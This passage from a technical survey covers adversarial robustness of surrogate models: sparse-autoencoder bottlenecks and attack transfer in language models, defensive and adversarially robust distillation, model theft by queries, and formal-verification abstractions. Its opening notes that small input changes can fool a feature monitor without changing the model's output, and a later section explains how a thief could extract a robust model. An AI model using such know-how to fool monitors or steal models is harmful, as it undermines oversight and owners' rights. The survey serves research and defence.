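Saiyed and colleagues also varied the number of active features in one model, Gemma-2 9B. Text made to attack original models worked on the version with the autoencoder 0.9% of the time with 11 active features and 21.2% of the time with 310. They take this as evidence that a tighter bottleneck disrupts attacks. But transfer in the other direction also rose overall, from 26.0% to 43.8%. More features may simply make the copy more like the original, which would explain both increases. A very tight bottleneck may also damage the model's ability to give any useful answer, harmful or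 not. Saiyed and colleagues do report a trade-off between protection and ordinary performance when they vary which layer they replace.

The readable features can be easy to manipulate. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that tiny changes to the input could alter which concepts an autoencoder identified, while the language model's own activations hardly changed. Different sets of features can add up to nearly the same activations, so this finding is compatible with better resistance to harmful requests. An attacker could therefore mislead someone monitoring the features without changing what the model does.

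## Students trained on a network's outputs

In distillation, the surrogate is another neural network, called the student, and the original network is called the teacher. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every class, whereas a surrogate tree usually learns only from final answers. Engineers mostly use distillation to replace a large network with one small enough to run on a phone. Researchers have also distilled networks that were already robust, to find out whether the student is robust too.

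### Learning from softened probabilities

The last step of a classifier, the softmax, turns the class scores z₁, z₂, … (called logits) into probabilities. Distillation first divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the logits for three classes are 10, 5 and 0. At T = 1, the probabilities are 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. At T = 5, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the classes stays the same, but the student can learn more from the classes to which the teacher gave low probabilities. For example, a badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", which shows that the image also resembles a 1, a fact the label "7" alone would leave out.

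The student trains until its softened probabilities q are close to the teacher's p on the training images. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero only if p and q are equal. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

A student distilled from an ordinary teacher gains no robustness. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) distilled a ResNet18 into two students. The teacher classified 94.75% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255. One student was also a ResNet18, and the other was a MobileNetV2, with about a fifth as many weights. They classified 94.92% and 93.53% of clean images correctly, but none under attack. This is expected, because by the 2δ argument a close copy shares its original's confident mistakes.

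### Defensive distillation

A few years earlier, distillation from an ordinary teacher had looked like a very strong defence. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network at a high temperature and recorded its softened probabilities on the training images. They then trained a second network, the student, with the same design and temperature on those probabilities. They hoped the softer labels would keep the student from fitting the training images too tightly, so that its output would change less for inputs close to them.

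Their attack changed a few pixels by a large amount, up to 112 of the 784 in an MNIST image, and aimed for one particular wrong class. They tried it on 100 images from each dataset, with all nine wrong classes as targets:

| Temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
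| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed clean accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points but made the gradients almost disappear. At T = 100, their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. Papernot and colleagues read this as a sign that the network had become smoother. But 10⁻⁴⁰ is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent at full precision, so the attack may have had no usable gradient to follow.

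They argued that the network would be smoother because, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. They expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity when the temperature returned to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the logits don't stay fixed. A network that has to give the right class a probability near 1 at T = 100 learns to make its logits about 100 times larger. They found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

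The distilled network no longer divides these large logits by 100 when it is in use. The gradient of the loss then vanishes for the same reason as in the binarised networks described earlier, so this is another case of gradient masking.

Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so it doesn't remove any adversarial examples. An attacker can undo the multiplication by dividing the logits by 100 before computing the gradient. With this correction and a few smaller changes to the original attack, Carlini and Wagner made a distilled network assign 96.4% of MNIST images to a wrong class they had chosen, changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels (about 36). On a network without distillation, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed about 45 pixels. Distillation clearly hadn't protected the network, though it may not have made it easier to fool, since Carlini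 and Wagner had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

Attacking the logits directly could avoid the vanishing gradient, but the original attack would still fail because it treats all logits as equally important. It won't change a pixel if doing so raises the target class's logit by 10 but another class's logit by 15, even when that other class would still have a probability of almost zero. Larger logits make this problem worse.

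Carlini and Wagner (2016) then built stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks. The average Euclidean size of the change needed was 2.2 on MNIST, up from 1.76 without distillation, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, up from 0.33. The CIFAR-10 increase is proportionally large, but a change of 0.60 is less than three brightness levels per colour value if spread evenly. On MNIST, the distillation temperature T had no visible effect on the size of the change (correlation −0.05). Carlini and Wagner could not explain why FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by T.

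A transfer attack also broke defensive distillation. The attack crafted examples on an undefended network until the target class's logit exceeded all the others by a margin κ. On MNIST, nearly all such examples transferred to another undefended network once κ reached about 20, and to a network distilled at T = 100 once κ reached 40.

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that both kinds of attack could evade the defence, and proposed a new version. It keeps the temperature at 1 and gives the student an extra class for outliers. They make the labels by running the first network 20 times on each training image, switching off different neurons at random each time. The more the network's logits vary across these runs, the more of the label's probability goes to the outlier class. An adversarial example counts as stopped if the student classifies it correctly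 or as an outlier.

On MNIST, the only dataset tested, this defense stopped a large share of the adversarial examples from two of the three attacks when the change to the image was below 4 in Euclidean distance. Direct and transferred attacks did about equally well, which is some evidence against gradient masking. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.41% to 97.28%.

### Copying a robust teacher on clean images

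Defensive distillation was meant to make the student more robust than its teacher. Goldblum and colleagues also tried teachers that were already robust, but still trained the student only on clean images. All the students in this table are MobileNetV2 networks, and the attack is again 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset with 100 classes.

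| Robust teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, attacked | Student, clean | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 76.54% | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 84.41% | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| WideResNet with TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 59.90% | 28.36% | 25.54% | 1.30% |

The student of the ResNet18 was trained without adversarial examples and kept 86% of its teacher's robust accuracy. Students of the more robust WideResNets kept a far smaller share.

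In the second row, the student was right on 92.49% of clean images and its teacher on 84.41%, so they disagreed on at least 8% of them. The student wasn't a very faithful copy, even without an attack. This is probably because the large teacher had nearly memorised its training images. Its probabilities on them would then be close to the true labels, so a student trained to match them would learn much the same thing as an ordinary classifier.

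Also training the student on the true labels has a similar effect. When Goldblum and colleagues gave these labels 1% of the weight in the loss, the robust accuracy of the ResNet18's student fell from 38.21% to 28.36%. At 5%, it fell to 9.65%, while clean accuracy rose to 91.58%.

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, doubted that distillation on clean images passes on much robustness. They repeated the experiment with ResNet50 students and a temperature (T) of 30. The students looked fairly robust when the attack ran at T = 1 but much less so at T = 30, which they attributed to vanishing gradients, as in defensive distillation. With a Euclidean budget of 1, robust accuracy was 20.89% for the student of a VGG11 and 2.83% for the student of a ResNet18, compared with 48.49% for a ResNet50 trained adversarially.

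Their setup may have caused this problem, because they also trained the teachers at T = 30. Distillation divides both networks' logits by the same temperature T, so the student's logits become inflated only if the teacher's are. Goldblum and colleagues say they trained their teachers with the standard methods, which would mean T = 1.

Two of Goldblum and colleagues' results are also evidence against gradient masking. The students of the ordinary teacher also trained at T = 30, and PGD still reduced their accuracy to 0%. A student of the robust ResNet18 kept 35.44% robust accuracy when distilled at T = 1, where temperature can't inflate the result. So most of the 38.21% is probably real, although a stronger attack might lower it.

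### Matching the layer before the output

Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that a teacher's probabilities carry too little information, because an accurate teacher's output is close to the true label. Their method, Robust Representation Matching, has the student copy the teacher's last hidden layer instead. If g_S(x) and g_T(x) are the two networks' activations in that layer, the student minimises

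λ · (classification loss) + (distance between g_S(x) and g_T(x))

on clean images. The distance depends on the angle between the two lists of activations. The weight λ is small, for example 0.005, but it can't be zero, because the student's output layer would then learn nothing. If the two layers have different sizes, an extra layer in one of the networks makes them equal.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet50 student kept 49.30% accuracy under attack when its teacher was a VGG11 and 48.67% when its teacher was a ResNet18, compared with 48.38% for a ResNet50 trained on adversarial examples. The attack was a strong version of PGD with ε = 8/255, 50 steps and 10 random starts. Training the student took about half an hour, compared with more than three hours for a fast form of adversarial training. The students had lower clean accuracy, at 76.17% with the VGG11 teacher and 80.32% with the ResNet18, compared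 with 85.50% for the adversarially trained network.

These students were larger than their teachers. Vaishnavi and colleagues also tried the reverse, using a robust ResNet50 as the teacher and a Euclidean budget of 1:

| Student | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 47.54% |
| ResNet18 | 40.56% |
| VGG19 | 28.03% |
| VGG11 | 23.74% |

The students are listed in order of complexity, which Vaishnavi and colleagues judge by how long one pass through the training data takes. They suggest that simpler networks are less able to compute the features a complex teacher relies on. The difference in design between ResNet and VGG networks can't be the whole explanation, since a ResNet50 learned well from a VGG11.

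A simple student may still be capable of more robustness than it inherits. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, a small AlexNet reached 51.72% accuracy under attack when trained to match the hidden layer of a much larger ResNet50, but 75.24% through its own adversarial training.

A related method transfers the teacher's features through the training data. It starts from an unrelated image and changes it until the robust teacher's last hidden layer responds as it did to the original training image. The student then trains on these rebuilt images in the ordinary way. In the same comparison on CIFAR-10, ResNet50 students kept only about 1% accuracy under attacks with a Euclidean budget of 1. Vaishnavi and colleagues suspect that the rebuilt images still contain some fragile features.

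### Matching gradients

A student can also learn how its teacher responds to small changes in the input. In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) trained students to match the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the pixels, again using only clean images. They penalised the squared distance between the two gradients. They also trained a discriminator, a third network, to distinguish the teacher's gradients from the student's, and rewarded the student for fooling it.

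The students' teachers were first trained for other tasks. One was a robust WideResNet for Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Chan and colleagues gave it a new output layer for CIFAR-10, trained only that layer, and then used the network to teach a student of the same design. Another teacher was a small robust network for MNIST. The table gives the students' accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 as the number of PGD steps grows. CIFAR-10 images are smaller than those the Tiny-ImageNet teacher was built for, so Chan and colleagues enlarged them, using a different method for each of the first two rows.

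| Student's teacher | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary resizing | 52.5% | 47.6% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, learned resizing | 58.8% | 44.5% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| MNIST | 63.6% | 56.9% | 43.5% | not reported |
| None (adversarial training) | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% | 45.3% |

The first student came within about two points of adversarial training, and its accuracy had nearly levelled off by 100 steps. The student of the MNIST network looked just as good at 20 steps, but its accuracy was still falling steeply. The accuracy of the student in the second row fell similarly and ended at 18.7%, so the 43.5% for the MNIST teacher is probably far too high.

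These students also probably did not inherit their robustness in the usual sense. With only a new output layer, the Tiny-ImageNet network kept 22.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step attack, about half of what its student kept. The MNIST network kept 0.12% under a 20-step attack and classified only a third of clean images correctly. Chan and colleagues argue that a network can be stable but inaccurate, because it may keep giving the same wrong answer under attack. The student could copy the stability from the teacher's gradients and learn the right answers from the labels.

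All of these students were at least as large as their teachers, so the experiments don't show how much robustness a smaller network would keep by matching gradients.

### Training the student under attack

The main method of Goldblum and colleagues, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), combines distillation with adversarial training. At each step, PGD looks for a change δ that fools the student as it currently stands. The student then trains to reduce

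KL( student's output at x + δ, teacher's output at x )

so it should give the same probabilities on the attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one. On harder tasks, they add a small term for the true labels. The next table compares this with distillation on clean images, with MobileNetV2 students throughout:

| Teacher | Teacher, attacked | Student from clean images, attacked | ARD student, attacked |
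|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 0% | 0% | 44.61% |
| Robust ResNet18 | 44.46% | 38.21% | 50.22% |
| Robust WideResNet (TRADES) | 56.61% | 21.69% | 50.42% |
| Robust WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.36% | 1.30% | 27.64% |

A MobileNetV2 trained adversarially without a teacher reached 46.90% on CIFAR-10 and 22.80% on CIFAR-100, three to five points below ARD. The ARD student trained with the TRADES teacher still had 49.98% accuracy after 1,000 steps of PGD.

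**Most of this robustness doesn't come from the teacher.** In the first row, a teacher with no robustness produced a student with 44.61%. Replacing that teacher with a robust ResNet18 added less than six points. Students can also be more robust than their teachers. A ResNet18 that learned from a robust ResNet18 reached 51.21%, compared with the teacher's 44.46%.

ARD is as slow as adversarial training. It takes about 41 hours on one graphics processor, compared with five for distillation on clean images. A faster version, which uses each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the student, also took about five hours. With the TRADES teacher, it reached 37.07%, compared with 21.69% for distillation on clean images.

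### What the student has to match, and where

These methods differ in how closely they constrain the student to match the teacher, and at which inputs. For one CIFAR-10 image, the teacher's probabilities give the student nine independent numbers to match. A typical last hidden layer in these experiments gives 512, and the gradient gives 3,072, one for each colour value in the image.

The teacher's probabilities constrain the student only at the clean image, so the student's robustness depends on how it behaves around that image. A student that also matches the teacher's gradient responds to very small changes much as the teacher does, but an attack with many steps can reach points where the two gradients differ. This may be why some of Chan and colleagues' students did well against 5-step attacks but badly against 100-step attacks.

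Training a student to match its teacher's hidden layer may make it harder to fool, even though the layer's activations don't directly show how the teacher responds to slightly altered images. A student that reproduces 512 activations on every training image has to detect much the same features as its teacher. If those features are hard to disturb in the teacher, they may be hard to disturb in the student too. A student that can't compute them has to approximate them with other features, which an attacker may find easier to change.

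ARD trains the student to give the teacher's answer for the clean image at points throughout the ball. If the teacher is right about a clean image and wrong about an attacked version of it, the student learns to give the right answer on both, and so to disagree with the teacher on the attacked version. Goldblum and colleagues also tried making the student match the teacher's output on the attacked image, which is closer to real imitation, and both clean and robust accuracy fell.

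### Copying a model through queries

In model extraction, somebody copies a model they don't own by sending it inputs and recording its outputs. The attacker who made substitutes for the Amazon and Google classifiers copied them this way to find their weaknesses. Someone else might use extraction to get a robust model without paying to develop it.

Someone stealing a network through its outputs normally sees neither its hidden layers nor its gradients, so they can't match hidden layers and would need many extra queries to estimate gradients. But adversarially robust distillation (ARD) needs only the teacher's outputs on clean images, because the attacks during training target the student. Goldblum and colleagues note that these outputs can be stored in advance. In their experiments, students of the robust ResNet18 reached about 38% robust accuracy with plain distillation and 50% with ARD,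 which gives a rough idea of what a well-equipped thief could achieve.

Their experiments also suggest which queries are worth making. In plain distillation, flipping and cropping the training images raised the student's robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%. Using adversarial examples made for the teacher gave 38.33%, hardly any better. These figures assume that the thief has the teacher's own training images and receives full class probabilities. A thief with other images, or with only the final answers, would probably do worse. ARD reached 44.61% with an ordinary teacher, so most of the copy's robustness would come from the thief's own adversarial training.

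### Small students and confident teachers

Later work has tried to explain why a more robust teacher often produces a less robust student, even when the student trains on adversarial examples. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to training images that a given student can't learn to classify robustly. To find these images, they trained 60 networks of each design on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random starts each. They then listed the images that all 60 got wrong, testing each network at the point in training where its robust accuracy peaked.

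| Student | Images that no network learned, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 |
| ResNet18 | 5,217 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 |

A student's size limits how many of the training images it can learn. MobileNetV2 cannot learn about 18% of them, compared with 3% for the largest network. The larger networks can learn most of the images that MobileNetV2 cannot, so the images are not simply faulty.

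A confident teacher makes matters worse. Suppose there are two classes, the teacher gives the right one a probability of q, and the student's output is f, which it converts to a probability σ(f) between 0 and 1. The derivative of the student's loss with respect to f is then

σ(f) − q

If a student detects no useful features in an image, f = 0 and σ(f) = 0.5. If the teacher also outputs 0.5, the derivative of the loss is zero and the image doesn't change the student. If the teacher outputs 1, the derivative is −0.5 and training keeps pushing f up, but the student can only fit this output by memorising noise in that image.

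Lee and Chung prove for a simplified two-layer network that an attacker can exploit this memorised noise. If the teacher is unsure, the student's error under attack goes to zero on images of the kind it can learn, but if the teacher is confident, the error stays at about one half or more, which is no better than guessing. Their proof assumes a student that cannot detect one of the two useful features at all, whereas a real small network may only be bad at detecting it.

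Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the theory. They replaced up to 20% of a training set of learnable images with unlearnable ones. As this share grew, ResNet18 students of a confident teacher became less robust, as did networks given ordinary adversarial training. The robustness of students of a less certain teacher stayed about the same.

They also compared two robust teachers across five distillation methods, including ARD. They measured each teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images by the entropy of its predictions, which for ten classes ranges from 0 (certain) to 2.30 (all classes equally likely).

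| Teacher's entropy | Student, clean | Student under AutoAttack | Drop from the peak during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.33% | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| 1.882 | 85.10% | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

These are averages over the five methods. The choice of teacher made a difference of about ten points, while methods under the same teacher differed by four to six. The two teachers also differ in size and training, so this comparison alone can't show that uncertainty caused the gap. But across a larger set of public models, students did better when their teachers were less certain about these images, and worse when their teachers were more robust.

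This may also explain Goldblum and colleagues' results with clean images, where the WideResNets passed on so little robustness. A large robust network can be confident about images that a MobileNetV2 can't learn robustly, so its probabilities give the student little more information than the true labels would. Lee and Chung suggest choosing a teacher by its entropy on the images that a single adversarially trained reference network fails to learn. This takes much less computation than training 60 networks.

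## Abstractions built for verification

A distilled student can be more or less robust than its teacher, because it is trained to match the teacher only on the training images. Researchers in formal verification want to prove that no input within the perturbation budget fools a network, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. They therefore build a smaller network, called an abstraction, with a formal link to the original that lets them transfer the proof. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, point out that pruned and distilled copies lack this link, so proofs about them can't be transferred.

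### Merging two neurons

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, merge neurons whose outputs stay close together throughout the perturbation ball. Suppose a network has two classes, and its score for the right class exceeds the other by

m = 2c + a − 2b

where a, b and c are the outputs of three hidden neurons. The network is right whenever m is positive. The verifier passes the whole ball through the earlier layers and finds that a and b both stay between 0.4 and 0.5. The abstraction drops these two neurons and replaces their contribution, a − 2b, with the full range it could take, from 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 to 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Its output is then an interval, from 2c − 0.6 to 2c − 0.3.

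If c = 0.6 and a = b = 0.45, the original gives 0.75 and the abstraction gives the interval from 0.6 to 0.9. The abstraction is a sound over-approximation because the interval contains the original's output at every input in the ball.

If c is at least 0.35 throughout the ball, the interval always starts at 0.1 or higher, so no attack within the budget can fool the original. If c can fall to 0.28, the interval can start at −0.04 and the proof fails, but the original may still be robust. For example, if a and b are always equal, a − 2b can't fall below −0.5, so m can't fall below 0.06. The proof fails in that case because the interval allows a = 0.4 and b = 0.5 together, which no input in the ball produces. After a failed proof, the verifier can restore some of the merged neurons and try again.

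### A guarantee in one direction

If some input in the ball fools the original, m is negative there. The abstraction's interval contains that negative value, so the proof must fail. **A sound abstraction can therefore never be certified robust at an image where the original can be fooled.** Simplifying a network this way doesn't add robustness. If the original withstands every possible attack on 80 of 100 images, a verifier can certify the abstraction on at most those 80. Merging more neurons widens the intervals, so the number of certified images tends to fall.

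Like the 2δ argument, this requires a bound on how much the two models differ throughout the ball, which the abstraction provides. The proofs for the interval-trained networks described earlier didn't cover the whole ball.

### Networks for avoiding aircraft collisions

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) builds abstractions that hold for every possible input, not just those in one ball. It rewrites each property as a limit on a single output, such as "the output never exceeds 50", and ensures that the smaller network's output is never below the original's.

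The method first splits each hidden neuron into up to four copies, so that raising any one copy can only push the output in one direction. It can then merge copies of the same kind. If raising two copies raises the output, the merged neuron gets the larger of their incoming weights on each connection and the sum of their outgoing weights.

In one example, two neurons compute max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) and max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) from non-negative inputs, with outgoing weights of 8 and 4. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, they contribute 8 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 40 to the output. The merged neuron computes max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) with an outgoing weight of 12, so it contributes 12 × 4 = 48 for the same input.

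If the limit is 50, this input does not violate it. If the limit is 45, the verifier may report the input as a violation, but the original network outputs 40 on it, so this is a false alarm. The method then splits a merged neuron and repeats the check. In the worst case, it undoes all the merging and verifies the original network.

Elboher and colleagues tested abstraction on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They ran the verifier Marabou with and without abstraction, for up to 20 hours per query. The median times cover only queries that both versions solved.

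| Queries | Solved without abstraction | Solved with abstraction | Median time without | Median time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 queries on two properties | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 robustness queries | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

Abstraction solved fewer of the robustness queries but was far faster on those it did solve. The abstractions that settled these queries averaged 104 neurons, compared with 310 in the original network. For the 90 other queries the average was 385, more than in the original, because the initial splitting enlarges the network.

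The robustness queries were also fairly easy. Elboher and colleagues picked inputs where the network's chosen advice led by a wide margin, so even loose bounds can be enough to prove robustness. They also checked only whether the second-best advice could overtake it, although the network chooses among five.

### Merging neurons that behave alike

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) merges neurons that give similar outputs on a set of images. It clusters these neurons, keeps one from each cluster, and adds the others' outgoing weights to that neuron's. On MNIST, this removed 5.7% of a network with six layers of 50 neurons, and 61.7% of one with six layers of 1,000. Accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points in each.

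The result is an ordinary smaller network that gives single values, not intervals. To carry a proof back to the original, Ashok and colleagues widen the bounds on each neuron by its distance from the neuron that replaced it, and these allowances build up from layer to layer. They tested this on a network with six layers of 300 neurons. The verifier DeepPoly, working on the original, proved it robust on 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. With abstraction, the whole procedure took 34 to 36 minutes:

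| Neurons removed | Images on which the proof carried over to the original |
|---|---|
| 14.7% | 195 |
| 15.3% | 190 |
| 18.1% | 63 |
| 19.4% | 0 |

At a 19.4% reduction in neurons, DeepPoly still proved the smaller network robust on 196 images, but the bounds had become too loose for any of these proofs to carry over to the original. The same original could lose 39.9% of its neurons while its accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Merging can therefore remove many more neurons when the aim is an accurate copy than when it is a proof about the original.

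Ashok and colleagues also suggest using the smaller network in place of the original, so that only the smaller one needs a proof. For the network with layers of 1,000 neurons, DeepPoly timed out after an hour on the original but finished in under 21 minutes on the copy. The copy is therefore easier to verify, but it may not be harder to fool.

DeepAbstract's guarantee also has a gap. Ashok and colleagues measure the distances between neurons only on the chosen images, but an attacker can use any image in the ball. If two neurons output zero on all the chosen images, their measured distance is zero. A small perturbation could still switch one on, and the bounds would omit its effect. Ladner and Althoff avoid this by bounding each neuron over the whole ball. They also report that clustering on data leaves 80% to 90% of the neurons in place once formal error bounds are required.

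Chau and colleagues' tool, LiNNA, replaces a neuron with a weighted sum of several others. For example, if a neuron's output is always close to half of neuron p's plus twice neuron q's, LiNNA deletes it, then adds half of its outgoing weights to p's and twice its outgoing weights to q's. In MNIST networks with 400 or more neurons, LiNNA removed 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy. An earlier method, which merges neurons with similar incoming weights, removed 55%.

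Chau and colleagues prove that the outputs of the two networks differ by at most

b(1 − a^(L−1)) / (1 − a), with a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε

Here L is the number of layers, including input and output, ‖W‖ is the largest norm of any layer's weights, and ε is the largest error in imitating a deleted neuron. The bound η limits how much weight the deleted neurons pass on, and λ is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU.

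If ‖W‖ = 2, η = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.51 for a network with three hidden layers and 8.1 for one with six, which would be much larger than most margins. Chau and colleagues measured errors far smaller than their bound. But the bound covers only the inputs on which ε was measured, as in DeepAbstract, and they didn't run a verifier, so the 80% is a result about accuracy only.

### A surrogate made of probabilities

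Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, use "abstraction" in a looser sense. They run the training images through a network and summarise each layer's activations as a few features, for example by principal component analysis. They divide each feature's range into intervals and build a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by tables of probabilities. The tables record how often each combination of intervals in one layer occurs with each interval in the next. In an MNIST example, when two features of one layer have the values 1 and 0, a feature of the next layer has a 0.05 probability of being 0.

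These probabilities describe images like those in the training data. An attacker chooses images deliberately, and so could produce an outcome with a probability of 5% every time. Even a probability of zero might only mean that no training image produced that outcome. Berthier and colleagues use the model to explain the network, to warn of unusual inputs and to generate test cases. A test case that makes the original network fail reveals a real failure, even if the model that generated it is rough.

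Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022), in *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, classify simplified networks by their mathematical relationship to the original. This relationship determines what a tester can conclude. The table adapts their scheme, with a separate row for bounds measured only on data:

| Relationship to the original | If a verifier proves the simpler model robust | If an input fools the simpler model |
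|---|---|---|
| Same output for every input | The original is robust | The input fools the original too |
| Interval contains the original's output throughout the ball | The original is robust | Possibly a false alarm; try the input on the original |
| Error bounded only on chosen data (DeepAbstract, LiNNA) | The original is robust if the error bound also holds in the rest of the ball | Try the input on the original |
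| No error bound (most pruned, quantised and distilled copies; Bayesian networks) | Nothing follows | Try the input on the original |

Nearly all the surrogates in the earlier sections belong in the last row.

### Towards larger networks

An abstraction that must hold for every possible input tends to give very wide output intervals. Manino and colleagues narrow them with GINNACER, which builds an abstraction that matches the original network exactly at one chosen input and gives an interval elsewhere. They found its intervals to be several orders of magnitude narrower than those of earlier abstractions that hold for all inputs, including Elboher and colleagues'. So far, GINNACER works only for fully connected ReLU networks.

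Ladner and Althoff instead build a new abstraction for each ball. Many neurons hardly vary within one ball, and neighbouring pixels in a convolutional network often produce nearly equal values, so the method can merge many neurons with little error. It also handles convolutional networks and activation functions other than ReLU.

Two papers from 2025 build on this way of merging. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses it to compute explanations, which are sets of input features proven sufficient to fix the network's answer, however the other features change within the budget. A set proven sufficient for the abstraction is also sufficient for the original network.

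The other paper, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, addresses bugs in verifiers. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose that the verifier produce two proofs for a separate program to check. One shows that the abstraction contains the original network, and the other shows that the abstraction has the required property. They had not yet evaluated the method. In their small worked example, merging three neurons gives an output range of −0.05 to 0.45. The property forbids negative outputs, so this range isn't enough to prove it, although the original network outputs 0.2 at the central input.

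Leading verifiers now mostly work on the original network instead of building a smaller one. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe 13 tools, nearly all of which compute bounds on the original directly. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, encloses each neuron's output between straight lines. For instance, if the input z to a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2.

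Combining these lines across the layers gives linear functions of the pixels that bound the network's score from above and below. Together they form a linear surrogate that is valid only inside the ball. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier treats negative and non-negative z as separate cases, because the neuron is exactly linear in each. The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

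One entry, SobolBox, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling inputs and searching for extreme values. The estimated range can be too narrow, because the search may miss inputs whose outputs fall outside it. Its developer therefore calls a verdict that a property holds "high-confidence but unsound".

Rounding can also limit what a sound proof guarantees. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round at every step, and different software rounds differently. When the margin is extremely small, a proof about the exact network may not hold for the one that runs.
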